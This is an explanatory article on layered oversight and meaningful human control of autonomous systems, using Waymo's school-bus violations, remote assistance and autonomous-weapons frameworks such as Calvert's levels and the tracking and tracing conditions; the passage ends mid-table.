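# Layered oversight of autonomous systems: how control is divided among components, operators and organisations

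## What is layered oversight of an autonomous system?

Layered oversight means that several parties, some close to an autonomous machine and some far from it, watch what it does and can change its behaviour. In a driverless taxi, for example, some of the software checks other software, remote staff answer the taxi's queries, a company writes and updates its program, and legislators and regulators set the rules it must follow. These layers work at different speeds, from a fraction of a second for the software to years for legislators. Much of the theory comes from a debate about autonomous weapons, and philosophers and engineers later applied it to cars and surgical robots.

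On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty driverless taxi run by Waymo approached an oncoming school bus on a street in Austin, Texas. The bus was picking up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account of the incident by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The taxi was the first vehicle to stop, and three cars then went past the bus. The taxi sent a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the taxi drove on past the stop arms. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

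Other parties had been responding to the same system's failures for months. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a loading school bus. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, had opened an evaluation of incidents in which Waymo vehicles failed to stop for school buses. Waymo said it had updated its software by 17 November, according to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026). In December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, which consisted of a software update. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) describes how the school district had recorded the violations with cameras on its buses and reported them to the police. The district had also asked Waymo to stop running taxis while school buses were out. Waymo refused, a district spokesperson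 told CBS News (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*).

The violations continued after the update. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query concerns whether the fix worked. *NHTSA opened a recall query*, from the online case registry The Machine Record, quotes the agency as finding that most of the reported incidents came after the fix. Waymo maintains that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are, and points out that none of the Austin incidents involved a collision.

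### The basic terms

An autonomous system is a technical system that carries out tasks with little or no human help while it runs. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, uses the term in much the same way. The definition includes "while it runs" because people wrote the Austin taxi's software, chose the city and staffed the help desk in Michigan. A subsystem is a part of the whole with its own task and responsible agent. It can be technical, like the braking software, or a person or an organisation. A layer is a group of components, people or bodies that act on the system from a similar distance. Calvert builds a general framework from such parts.

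A layer's distance from the vehicle is largely a matter of when it acts and how directly it affects what happens. Eleven days after the Austin incident, a Waymo taxi in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car. The taxi braked by itself. The NTSB reports that a remote agent called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb. The agent in Michigan could do nothing about the impact, and federal investigators arrived later still, but their recommendations may change how every car in the fleet behaves near a school.

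Control is the ability to change a system's behaviour, directly or through others. Oversight is narrower. It means deliberately monitoring a system, with the power to intervene, in order to reduce risk. Both differ from operation, because an operator does the task, whereas an overseer watches something or someone else do it and can step in. The remote agent in the Austin case fits neither role neatly. Under the industry definition that the NTSB cites, remote assistance is information or advice to a driverless vehicle, so the agent neither steered nor braked, yet one word of advice set the car moving. The school district, by contrast, watched the taxis closely but could not stop one, so its monitoring became oversight only when a body with more power acted on it.

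Writers on automation often sort human involvement by "the loop", the cycle in which a machine senses, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person to approve each critical action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can step in during the action, though people may have set limits on it beforehand. These terms describe a single decision better than a whole system. The Austin taxi drove most of its journey without anyone's approval, then put a person in the loop for one question. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, likewise reject a single level of human control for all weapons and uses.

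Accountability concerns what happens to the controllers. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a superior or a journalist. For Bovens the possibility of consequences is essential, because without it the actor is merely supplying information. Transparency is not enough either, because a company can publish a great deal without any particular body scrutinising it. The statement Waymo posted on its website about the Santa Monica collision does not amount to accountability in this sense. Nor does its press office's failure to answer a reporter's emailed questions about school buses, which Blad notes.

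The forum need not impose the consequences itself. Bovens gives the example of ombudsmen and audit offices, which expose failings and leave it to parliament to apply pressure. Similarly, the NTSB cannot enforce safety rules, but transport companies typically adopt its recommendations, according to Lung and Carlson. Accountability in this sense also concerns past conduct, although the prospect of having to explain oneself may well change conduct in advance. Oversight can begin before the conduct takes place.

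### From one operator to a chain of decisions

Most of this theory builds on the phrase "meaningful human control". Article 36, a campaign group, introduced it into the controversy over "killer robots" in 2013 (Kwik, 2022, *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*). Within a few years it had become a central theme of the talks on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Almost everyone agreed that weapons should stay under such control, but there was little agreement about what it was. Richard Moyes of Article 36 later explained that the lack of a precise definition was deliberate and left room for negotiation.

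In practice, the discussion narrowed to one operator and one weapon at the moment of use. Article 36 argued that a person who presses a fire button when a computer prompts them, with no real awareness of the situation, does not substantively control the weapon. That seems right, but it is only about the person pressing the button.

Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, replied that this picture ignores how armed forces work. An earlier version of the argument, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross as *Autonomous weapons* (2018), describes a routine mission. An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound with satellite-guided bombs on a cloudy night with heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, the aim points, a recommended mix of weapons, a weather forecast and an estimate of the likely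 harm to civilians. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already vetted the target, and the pilot gathers no intelligence and does no legal analysis at any stage. Once the pilot is within range, the onboard computer suggests when to release the bomb. The pilot presses the switch, probably without ever seeing the compound, and the bomb steers itself.

If control is judged by what the operator does at the fire button, this pilot might not have meaningful control, even in an ordinary crewed aircraft. Ekelhof concludes that one should examine how the military organisation as a whole secures control over critical targeting decisions, rather than focus on the operator. This control is distributed among many people, and sometimes machines. Each settles part of the decision at a different stage, in some cases before anyone has chosen a weapon.

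The account of practice is well grounded in interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners and in observation of exercises and war games. However, the mission suits the argument unusually well because the target is fixed, the weather hides it and the risk to civilians is low. Ekelhof grants that a pilot sent after an unexpected target may play a very different part in keeping the attack lawful. Showing that armed forces distribute control also does not show that they distribute it well. The pilot relies on superiors, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance, and an error in any of these could go uncorrected.

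Some participants in the original debate say they never held the narrow view. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law says that Moyes's early arguments did not require physical control of a weapon, and calls "the loop" an unhelpful construct. Either way, the wider view has gained support. A series at Just Security gives separate roles to software developers, commanders and operators, who make decisions at different stages. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* imagines a drone that requests its operator's permission to strike, gets no answer in time, and fires with one second left, killing six noncombatants. The article argues that it would be a mistake to ask only whether the operator had control. One would at least also want to know who decided what the drone should do when no answer came.

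Kwik's framework centres on a single person, the commander. It combines proposals from 2013 to 2021 into five elements, arranged in the order a commander would meet them. The commander first needs awareness of the weapon, its surroundings and how the two will interact. The commander then decides whether to use this weapon at all, a step called "weaponeering", and exercises context control by restricting the targets, the area or the time. Awareness and context control together make the effects predictable, and accountability depends on all the earlier elements. One form of context control is a live link through which someone can supervise the weapon and abort an attack, although the literature is split on whether such a link is strictly necessary.

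Kwik's framework centres on the "Deployer", the person who decides to send the weapon out, usually a commander. The Deployer may delegate supervision to an operator. Calvert mistakenly describes the operator as the central figure, and criticises the framework for leaving out other people who influence the weapon. That criticism still holds, because Kwik acknowledges that designers determine which settings a commander can adjust and how far anyone can understand the software, but confines the framework to the operational phase.

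A programmer may understand a weapon but be too far removed from the attack to be blamed for it, while a commander is closely involved but can plead ignorance of how the weapon works. Kwik therefore requires the commander to understand the weapon, so that one person has both the knowledge and the close involvement. This is attractive where there is a chain of command, but it fits a taxi fleet less well, because no officer assesses each journey and the closest equivalent to a Deployer is a company.

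### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give a more general account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They ask what makes control morally significant, wherever it is located, starting from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility. On that theory, a person has the control over an action that responsibility requires if the process that produces the action responds to reasons and is the person's own. For example, an agoraphobic person who sees a stranger in trouble outside, and knows that helping would be right, may still be unable to leave the house because the process does not respond to that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, and turn the theory into two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

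Tracking is the condition that a system's behaviour changes with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The system must follow the facts, so that it would register children if they were present and would not if they were absent. Its behaviour must also follow what people have reason to do about those facts, and change if those reasons changed. Both requirements concern what would happen across a range of circumstances, so a good record in familiar conditions proves little. The reliability required depends on the purpose.

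A well-known image classifier fails the condition. It was very successful at sorting photographs of wolves and huskies, but researchers found that it was responding to the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest a system that arguably meets the condition, a vehicle that cannot deal safely with pedestrians or cyclists but runs in lanes that keep them out. This arrangement respects people's reason for not wanting anyone run over, partly because of how the road planner designed the lanes.

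The Austin taxi is a harder case. The car stopped for the bus on its own but, with its remote agent involved, drove on while children were boarding, so the combined system did worse at that moment than the car alone. Some two dozen incidents in one city, several after a software fix, are reason to doubt that the system tracks, though a single error would not settle the question.

Tracing is the condition that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to see that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case that fails this condition. The programmers of a weapon know its limits well but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate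 what the weapon can do because they lack training. No individual meets both requirements, which leaves a responsibility gap.

In their example, a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. The attack traces back to someone who understood the weapon and was answerable for it, and the weapon tracks the commander's reasons, bad as they are. The system therefore meets both conditions for meaningful human control. Such control does not guarantee good conduct, but it does ensure that someone is answerable for what the system does.

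Neither tracking nor tracing requires the relevant person to be the operator. Tracking requires the system to follow human reasons, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state that these need not always be its operator's, provided that the system sufficiently follows the relevant reasons of others, such as designers, programmers, legislators or policy-makers. If a passenger in a hurry wanted the taxi to pass the bus, a taxi that waited would be following the Texas legislature instead and would be no less under human control. Whose reasons should prevail is a separate question, and later work places such people on a scale by how close they are to the machine. Under tracing, the person who understands the system may have designed it years before anyone used it.

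These conditions are strict enough that they do not make almost everybody a controller. Legislators who pass a law about a car control it only to the extent that the car would behave differently if the law were different. On East Oltorf Street that January morning, the law requiring the car to wait made too little difference to what the car did.

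## How can a system be divided into layers?

To find out where the Texas law lost its influence on the Austin taxi, one needs a description of the parties involved and how they are connected. Calvert offers a general description, meant for any autonomous system. Other researchers divide such systems by stage of use or by type of oversight, and one proposal divides them by what someone is approving.

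### Calvert's three levels

Calvert sorts subsystems into three levels by how close they are to the machine. The nearest level consists of the technology, including its physical parts and software, and its user. Calvert treats machine and user as one unit of control because they either share the task or hand it back and forth, with one supervising while the other acts. A remote controller or supervisor is a borderline member of this level, since they may be far away but can directly influence what the machine does. They may also serve as a backup if the machine and its user lose control.

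The middle level contains the designers and manufacturers, the training of users, and the environment in which the machine operates. Designers shape the system at the start and usually keep changing it through software updates. Training shapes users in much the same way. The environment includes roads, weather, other people and other machines, and it affects what the system does without anyone redesigning it. It fits this level less well because a subsystem is supposed to have a responsible agent, and some parts of the environment, such as rain, have none, though others, such as lane closures and school buses, do.

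The outer level consists of government, regulators and society. Governments and regulators decide what requirements a design must meet and how people may use it, and sometimes they manage the environment too. Society is the most distant subsystem, but many of the norms behind these rules come from it, and public pressure can influence regulators, manufacturers or users. Calvert notes that this pressure often needs a trigger, such as something the system did in public, so the diagram has a line running outwards from the environment to society. Calvert deliberately leaves society as a single box, although it includes people and organisations with conflicting interests, such as a school district that wants the taxis off the road while children are boarding and a commuter who relies on them.

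### Two kinds of updating

Calvert calls whatever is close to the machine's behaviour, in time and causation, "proximal", and whatever is far from it "distal". In *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023) use the same words for two ways a system can improve. In explicit distal updating, somebody outside decides to change the machine or its user, for example with a software release, a regulation or a training course. In implicit proximal updating, the user or the machine learns on the spot. A driver who almost runs into a braking car may leave a longer gap next time, and software that learns from experience could do the same.

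The other two combinations also occur. A driver who sets a speed limiter makes an explicit change at close range, and a road rebuilt for unrelated reasons may happen to make automated driving easier to control. Calvert and colleagues leave both combinations out of their diagram because vehicle designers cannot rely on them.

Two cases from 2021 show how information from the road can lead to a distal update. Tesla had changed its software to let people play video games on the central screen while the car was moving. The company said the games were for passengers, but nothing stopped drivers from playing when they were supposed to be monitoring the automated driving. After a media outcry, NHTSA opened an investigation covering more than half a million cars, and within about a week Tesla locked the games while the car was in motion. Mercedes-Benz found that some of its cars could show television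 and internet programmes during driving, reported itself to NHTSA and recalled the cars.

Both companies changed their software. Tesla did so after the information had gone through the public and the regulator, whereas Mercedes-Benz acted on what it had found itself. This more direct route works without anyone being outraged, but only if the manufacturer looks for its own faults and admits them.

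People can receive distal updates too, such as training. Calvert and colleagues cite an experiment on automated cars. Drivers who had only an operating manual took almost ten times as long as drivers with specific training to give the road their full attention when they needed to.

The distinction between proximal and distal updating is less clear for software that learns. Suppose every taxi in a fleet sends its recordings to the company, which retrains the software and releases a new version. The cars have in a sense learned from experience, and Calvert counts learning by a collective of machines as proximal. But engineers also decided to make the change, which would make it distal. For oversight, it probably matters more whether anyone checks a change before it reaches the road.

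### Drawing the diagram

To apply the framework to a particular system, Calvert proposes five steps:

1. Identify the subsystems and mark each one as proximal or distal.
2. Set out the proximal process. List every person or machine that can directly operate the system, and ask how much control each has and how each could learn to do better. Calvert recommends a separate drawing for this part.
3. Set out the distal process. List the people and organisations that can influence the system during design, testing or use, and ask what changes each could realistically make. This is also the point at which to plan how to evaluate the system once it is running.
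4. Work out tracing. Follow the chain of control from each person to the machine, check that the people along it have the necessary knowledge and ability, perhaps through a licence or certificate, and decide where the system needs backups.
5. Work out tracking. Ask whether the system follows people's reasons and intentions, and involve those people in its design and continuing evaluation.

A diagram suits tracing, because a chain of control can be drawn, but it does not suit tracking, which Calvert concedes is "more difficult to capture". The paper's scope also excludes the technical side of tracking, which is how software comes to respond to human reasons. This is a serious limitation, because a diagram of the Austin taxi could correctly show a line from the legislature to the regulator, another to Waymo and another to the car without showing whether the car followed the law.

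The earlier work by Calvert and colleagues includes a formula for this, roughly *R*(car) → *R*(human) + *b*. It means that the reasons built into the car's software should approximate human reasons, plus a safety buffer *b* in case the two diverge. The buffer might be extra time for a driver to take over, or a request for confirmation. The formula is best read as a statement of the aim, because a few seconds of extra time cannot literally be added to a reason, and the work gives no method for measuring how far the car's reasons are from a human's.

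Calvert has also not tested the framework on a real system. The framework synthesises existing literature on weapons, cars and healthcare, and Calvert consulted six experts about which related concepts to include. The paper reports no data. Its longest example is a short sketch of AI diagnosis in a hospital. The hospital would have to state whether physicians, the hospital itself or the supplier is ultimately responsible for a diagnosis, and physicians would approve each diagnosis before treatment. The Tesla and Mercedes-Benz cases are real, but Calvert and colleagues used the diagram to describe them afterwards, and neither company used it to find the fault.

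### An example: a driverless taxi fleet

A taxi fleet is a good test of the framework because no one in the car is driving. This example is a simplified version of Waymo's fleet. In February 2026 the company had 3,000 vehicles, which each week drove over four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides in total, according to Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026). About 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time, about one for every 43 vehicles. By the end of November the fleet had grown to 4,488 vehicles.

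The table lists the main subsystems, starting with those closest to the car. The times are order-of-magnitude figures for how long a change takes once somebody or something has started to make it.

| Subsystem | Who runs it | What it can change | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | The company's engineers, in advance | Steering, braking, speed and route | Fractions of a second |
| Runtime monitor, a component that watches the driving software and can override it | The company's safety engineers, in advance | Whether the car carries on or stops | Fractions of a second |
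| Passenger | The passenger | The destination, or a request to pull over | Seconds to minutes |
| Remote assistance | Agents on shift | How the car interprets a scene it has asked about | Seconds |
| Event response team | Specialist staff | The position of a stopped car, and contact with emergency services | Minutes |
| Roads and other road users | Road authorities, police, bus drivers, other motorists | The situations the car meets | Moment to moment |
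| Fleet operations | The company's managers | Where and when the cars run, and how many agents are on duty | Hours |
| Training of remote staff | The company's trainers | What agents know and how they answer | Weeks |
| Software design | The company's engineers | The behaviour of every car in the fleet | Weeks to months |
| State regulator | The state's motor vehicle department | Whether the cars may drive, and on which roads | Hours to days |
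| Federal bodies | NHTSA and the NTSB | Recalls and safety recommendations | Months to years |
| Legislature | Elected members | Traffic law and the regulators' powers | Years |
| Public | Residents, schools, journalists | Pressure on the company and the authorities | Days to years |

The passenger is the user but plays almost no part in the driving. In practice, the remote agent takes over part of the role that Calvert gives to the user, and the training subsystem applies to the agent instead. Waymo's passengers need no training, but its agents must hold driving licences and pass checks on their driving history, colour vision and spatial recognition.

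How much control remote assistance agents have over the car depends on the company. Waymo says that its agents advise the cars and "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The agents work from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Only the event response team, which is in the United States and deals with crashes and other safety incidents, can move a stopped vehicle, by prompting it to go forward at two miles an hour. TechYes' *Robotaxi remote assistance markey investigation waymo tesla* (2026) reports that Tesla's remote workers occasionally drive a car themselves, at up to ten miles an hour.

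Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive* reports a median one-way connection delay of about 150 milliseconds from Waymo's American centres and 250 from abroad. The remote agent presumably takes longer, having to look at an unfamiliar street and work out what is happening. According to the same summary, agents respond only when a car requests help, and the software resolves most of these requests before anyone answers. The car may also reject the agent's advice.

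In February 2026 the US senator Ed Markey sent seven companies 14 questions about these arrangements, and his office used the answers in its *Remote assistance investigation report* (2026). Staff qualifications and response times varied considerably, and none of the companies disclosed how often remote staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). This makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much the cars depend on them. Every company claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. Senator Markey's office (2026) replied that the NTSB's investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on this, and in Austin the car did act on a wrong answer. Koopman's *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) argues that one should judge whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe in combination.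 That seems right, and it is close to Calvert's idea of joint control, with the agent in place of the user.

The outer levels can sometimes act quickly. On 17 November 2026, KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had ordered Waymo off the freeways after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. The same day, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported that the company had stopped using freeways throughout the country. Until then it had allowed its cars on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where a Californian regulator has no authority.

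The order narrowed the fleet's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. A regulator can do this quickly because no one has to repair the software. The recalls took a little longer, but by 30 November Waymo had recalled all 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The problems included cars entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police officers' hand signals.

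### Adding time: the nine blocks

The Comprehensive Human Oversight framework, devised in 2021 for autonomous weapons, has a technical layer for the machine, a socio-technical layer for the people who work with it, and a governance layer for the institutions above them. Unlike Calvert's levels, it also distinguishes between the periods before, during and after deployment. Combining the three layers with the three periods gives nine blocks, each of which should contain some means of control.

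Before deployment, institutions need to decide who answers to whom, operators need to understand the weapon's limits and set suitable restrictions, and the weapon needs the right input. During deployment, operators must be able to supervise the weapon while it compares its results with its goals. After deployment, it must be technically possible to find out what the weapon did, operators must be able to explain it, and an institution must be able to demand that explanation and impose sanctions.

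The framework's designers searched the academic literature and found no process at the governance layer that let an institution oversee a weapon during deployment. This gap also affects neighbouring blocks, because a body that investigates later has no independent record to check the operators' account against.

They then looked at the instruments that the Dutch armed forces already use, and could put something in every block:

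| Layer | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Mission mandate from the UN or NATO | Targeting process | Evaluation for parliament, sometimes a second review after five years |
| Socio-technical | Rules of engagement, limits on the area of operation | Forward air controller, who can apply different levels of control over a weapon's release | After-action report, which goes through the military police to the public prosecutor |
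| Technical | Weapon control status | Feedback in some guided missiles | Assessment of the damage |

The targeting process fills the block that the literature had left empty, but the table is less reassuring than it looks because no independent institution monitors that process. The armed forces run it themselves, as a planning cycle that goes from the commander's objectives to an assessment of the results. Most weapons also have no feedback once someone has fired them.

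The end of one mission is also weakly connected to the start of the next. After-action reports can lead to new rules of engagement fairly easily, since the military controls both. The findings of a national review often don't reach the next mandate, partly because the Netherlands carries out the review and the UN or NATO writes the mandate.

Autonomous weapons create a second gap, in the socio-technical layer during deployment. People still set the goal, but the weapon chooses how to reach it, so nobody has continuing control over its specific actions. The framework's proposed remedies are a monitoring process at the governance level, a new mechanism for operators, or a technical control on the weapon's goal. The choice among them is left to later research, so the framework is more useful for locating a missing control than for supplying one.

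The grid does not transfer neatly to taxis, because a taxi fleet runs every day, whereas a military mission ends. When one ride is over, the fleet is still deployed, and an investigation of that ride may change the rest of the deployment. The governance block during deployment is not empty either, since California could order the cars off the freeways while the service was running. But the state was responding to encounters that had already happened, not monitoring the cars as they approached the roadworks.

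### Three kinds of human oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for overseeing AI systems in high-risk uses, which came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. The framework starts with the people who do the overseeing. It separates the task, including the AI system and anyone who works with it, from the oversight of that task, and divides the oversight into at least three layers.

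Real-time oversight means watching the system continuously and correcting or stopping individual outputs before they do harm. In a hospital, a radiologist might override a wrong result from a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and changes the system to prevent future harm. For example, a developer might notice that a model's accuracy is drifting and retrain it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations, and differs from the other two layers in its purpose rather than its speed. Gaube and colleagues describe it as real-time monitoring too, but their example is an officer who uses patients' reports to require retraining, which would presumably take weeks.

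The layers consist of roles, so one person can have several roles. The radiologist both uses and oversees the program, and may report a recurring error to the developers. In every layer, the overseer follows the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. Gaube and colleagues also recognise wider influences such as law, drawing on Jens Rasmussen's model of risk management.

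Their most practical contribution is a set of conditions for the cycle to work. Successful monitoring has three:

- Information availability: the relevant signs must exist in a form that the overseer can get at in time.
- Information detection: the overseer must notice them, which a poor display or lack of training can prevent.
- Information interpretation: the overseer must judge correctly what they mean.

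Intervention has two further conditions. "Oversight capability" covers the overseer's authority, skill, willingness, understanding of the situation and coordination with other overseers. "Intervention feasibility" covers whether a suitable action is available and whether its benefits at that moment outweigh its drawbacks and risks.

In the Austin case, these conditions distinguish failures that look alike on a box-and-line diagram. The remote agent might have answered wrongly because the picture did not show the stop arms clearly, because the agent overlooked them, or because the agent misunderstood what they meant. Each cause would need a different repair. The school district met all three conditions for monitoring but lacked the authority to intervene.

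If Waymo's agents respond only to requests and do not watch live feeds, they are not monitoring the cars continuously, so the fleet has hardly any human oversight that meets the definition of real-time. Software would then do almost all the checking that happens within seconds. This may well be safer, but people may imagine something different when they hear that 70 agents are overseeing 3,000 cars.

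Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template. Its users describe the task, the AI system, the people and the organisation. For each layer of oversight they then record who is responsible, what technology and authority those people have, and how they monitor, assess, decide and intervene. Members of the team filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis.

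In the hiring case, a program scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. The developers trained it on 1,000 earlier applicants. It makes more transcription errors when the sound is poor, particularly for non-native English speakers, and these errors can lower an applicant's score. A hiring manager checks whether the program is suitable for each applicant, using a tool that warns of poor audio and transcription errors. A technician watches for differences between groups of applicants, and compliance officers judge whether reported problems amount to unfairness.

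Filling in the template exposed a risk of diffusion of responsibility between two formally designated overseers, where each does less because the other could act. The technician and the compliance officers can both stop the program, and both deal with fairness. The hiring manager can only disregard a score and report the problem, and is also responsible for filling jobs quickly. Any of them might reasonably assume that another was dealing with the problem. The air traffic control case has a similar risk, since it may be unclear whether a controller or the controller's supervisor should respond to a faulty prediction.

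Finding such a problem on paper, before it affects an applicant, is useful, but the evidence shows only that the templates can do this. Specialists within the team completed them for example scenarios and did not measure whether any organisation then made fewer mistakes. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as effective when it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and the framework has not been tested against that standard.

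### Model, system and site

The frameworks so far mostly divide up people and institutions. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026) divides up the approvals a robot should have before it starts work. ARC, short for Autonomous Robotics Compliance, comes from Wybe Labs, a company that is also developing two of the three layers. The framework's central idea is that being able to do a task does not give a robot permission to do it.

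The first approval is model validation, which uses a benchmark from Google DeepMind to test whether the underlying AI model respects physical safety limits. The second is system certification, in which an independent body should judge whether the complete robot, with its sensors and motors, is good enough for a particular kind of work. The last is site authorisation, in which the site's operator and a named responsible person decide whether that robot may do a given type of task at the site.

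Eide and Holt give the example of a care home resident who tells a robot, "Give me my insulin." Even if the robot is physically able to do so, it should recognise that giving medicine is outside its authority, decline without upsetting the resident, inform the nursing staff and record what happened. Eide and Holt claim that the DeepMind benchmark shows current models failing at this, with violation rates of at least 30%. However, that figure comes from models released in 2025, and from tests of physical limits such as how much force a robot may use. Staying within those limits is a different ability from recognising that one is not allowed to give insulin.

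A second hypothetical example shows why they want a score for each ability rather than a single total. A robot that delivers meals in a care home scores 920 for respecting safety limits but only 720 for coping with unfamiliar situations, below an illustrative minimum of 750. Its weighted average of 857 would conceal this weakness. The robot therefore starts with provisional permission and closer supervision. To earn more independence, it must complete at least 400 supervised hours at the site, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which allows one intervention in the first 400 hours. It must also follow its fallback procedure at least 98% of the time and have no serious unresolved incident. If it later fails to meet the conditions, it automatically loses a level of autonomy.

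ARC also covers software that changes after approval. It allows more autonomy to a robot whose updates are tested before release than to one that learns freely on site. Its limits are strictest for robots that learn from a whole fleet, unless each site checks the changes. This rule is clearer than the division between distal and proximal updating because it depends on whether somebody has examined the change.

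Eide and Holt describe the thresholds as informed proposals without empirical validation, and no regulator has adopted the scheme. Authorising each robot separately would also be cumbersome for several thousand taxis running the same software. But permission that depends on the place can work for taxis too. California's order withdrew permission for Waymo's cars to use freeways without waiting for a new assessment of everything they could do. Eide and Holt leave open who should have the power to issue and revoke certificates, but for taxis in California, the Department of Motor Vehicles can already withdraw permission to use a road.

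## What does distance from the technology mean, and whose reasons prevail?

Calvert sorts people into levels by their distance from the machine. This idea of distance comes from traffic psychology and the philosophy of action, and it describes fairly well how people's reasons bear on what a machine does. Some writers also use it to decide whose reasons should prevail when they conflict, but its inventors admit that this also requires moral and political judgement.

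### Michon's three levels of driving

In 1985 the psychologist John Michon divided driving into three levels. At the strategic level, a driver plans the trip, including the route and whether to go by car. At the tactical level, the driver chooses manoeuvres such as overtaking, turning or stopping. At the operational level, the driver steers, brakes and changes gear. Strategic decisions cover minutes or hours, tactical ones seconds and operational ones hundreds of milliseconds, according to *Learning Personalized Discretionary Lane-Change Initiation for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2020). Each level constrains the one below. For example, a driver who has decided to take the next exit must get into the correct lane, which requires particular movements of the wheel.

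The model suits automation because a driver can hand over some levels of control and keep others. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) describes a division in which the user determines the overall trip and the machine handles the manoeuvres and steering. A passenger in a driverless taxi has little control beyond this strategic level.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, object that Michon's model makes control too easy to have. On their reading, someone controls a vehicle to the extent that it responds to their plans, manoeuvres or operations. A passenger would then control a taxi simply because it was heading for the right address, however it drove there. Software could count as a controller too, although nobody can hold software responsible for a crash. The model also covers only the driver, so it leaves out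 legislatures and car designers.

### The proximity scale

To include these other people, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio drew on philosophical work on how reasons explain actions. Elizabeth Anscombe observed that an intention can accompany an action or come well before it, as when someone intends to see a film tonight but hasn't yet acted on it. Michael Bratman argued that plans coordinate a person's later intentions and to some extent resist reconsideration. Joseph Raz added that rules and norms can be reasons for action because they structure people's intentions much as plans do.

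The proximity scale orders all these reasons by how closely they influence a system's behaviour. Society's norms, such as that people should not endanger one another on the road, are at the far end. Governments turn some of these norms into laws, which limit what drivers may plan. The driver's own reasons are closer. In Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's example, a driver wants to do well in her profession, so she plans to go to bed early. She therefore wants to get home, so she intends to leave the motorway and, to do that, to steer right. Each of these reasons explains why the car steers right. Donald Davidson called this the "accordion effect", because one can stretch or squeeze the description of an action to include more or fewer of the reasons behind it.

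A person can have a distal reason without any of the proximal ones. For example, someone who takes a bus home forms no intention about each turn. A system can therefore serve people's reasons while they do nothing, which is why Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think that automation need not reduce human control.

Some evidence suggests that the scale matches how specialists think. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) used interviews with experts to identify the reasons that should guide an automated car's manoeuvres. The type of reason was related to how close the people concerned were to the vehicle, and several reasons often applied to a single manoeuvre. The interviews cannot show whether automated cars actually respond to these reasons.

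### Time, steps and generality

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio measure proximity by time and complexity. Complexity covers both how general a reason is and how many steps separate it from the behaviour. "Drive safely" is more general than "brake now", which applies to a single situation. A law is several steps removed because it affects a car only through the decisions of regulators, companies or drivers. In ordinary driving, time, steps and generality mostly go together. Pressing the brake is immediate, direct and specific, unlike a traffic law.

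Automation can pull them apart:

| Case | Time to take effect | Steps in between | Generality | Vehicles affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A driver brakes | Under a second | Almost none | One movement | One |
| A remote agent answers a taxi's question | Seconds | The car's software | One scene | One |
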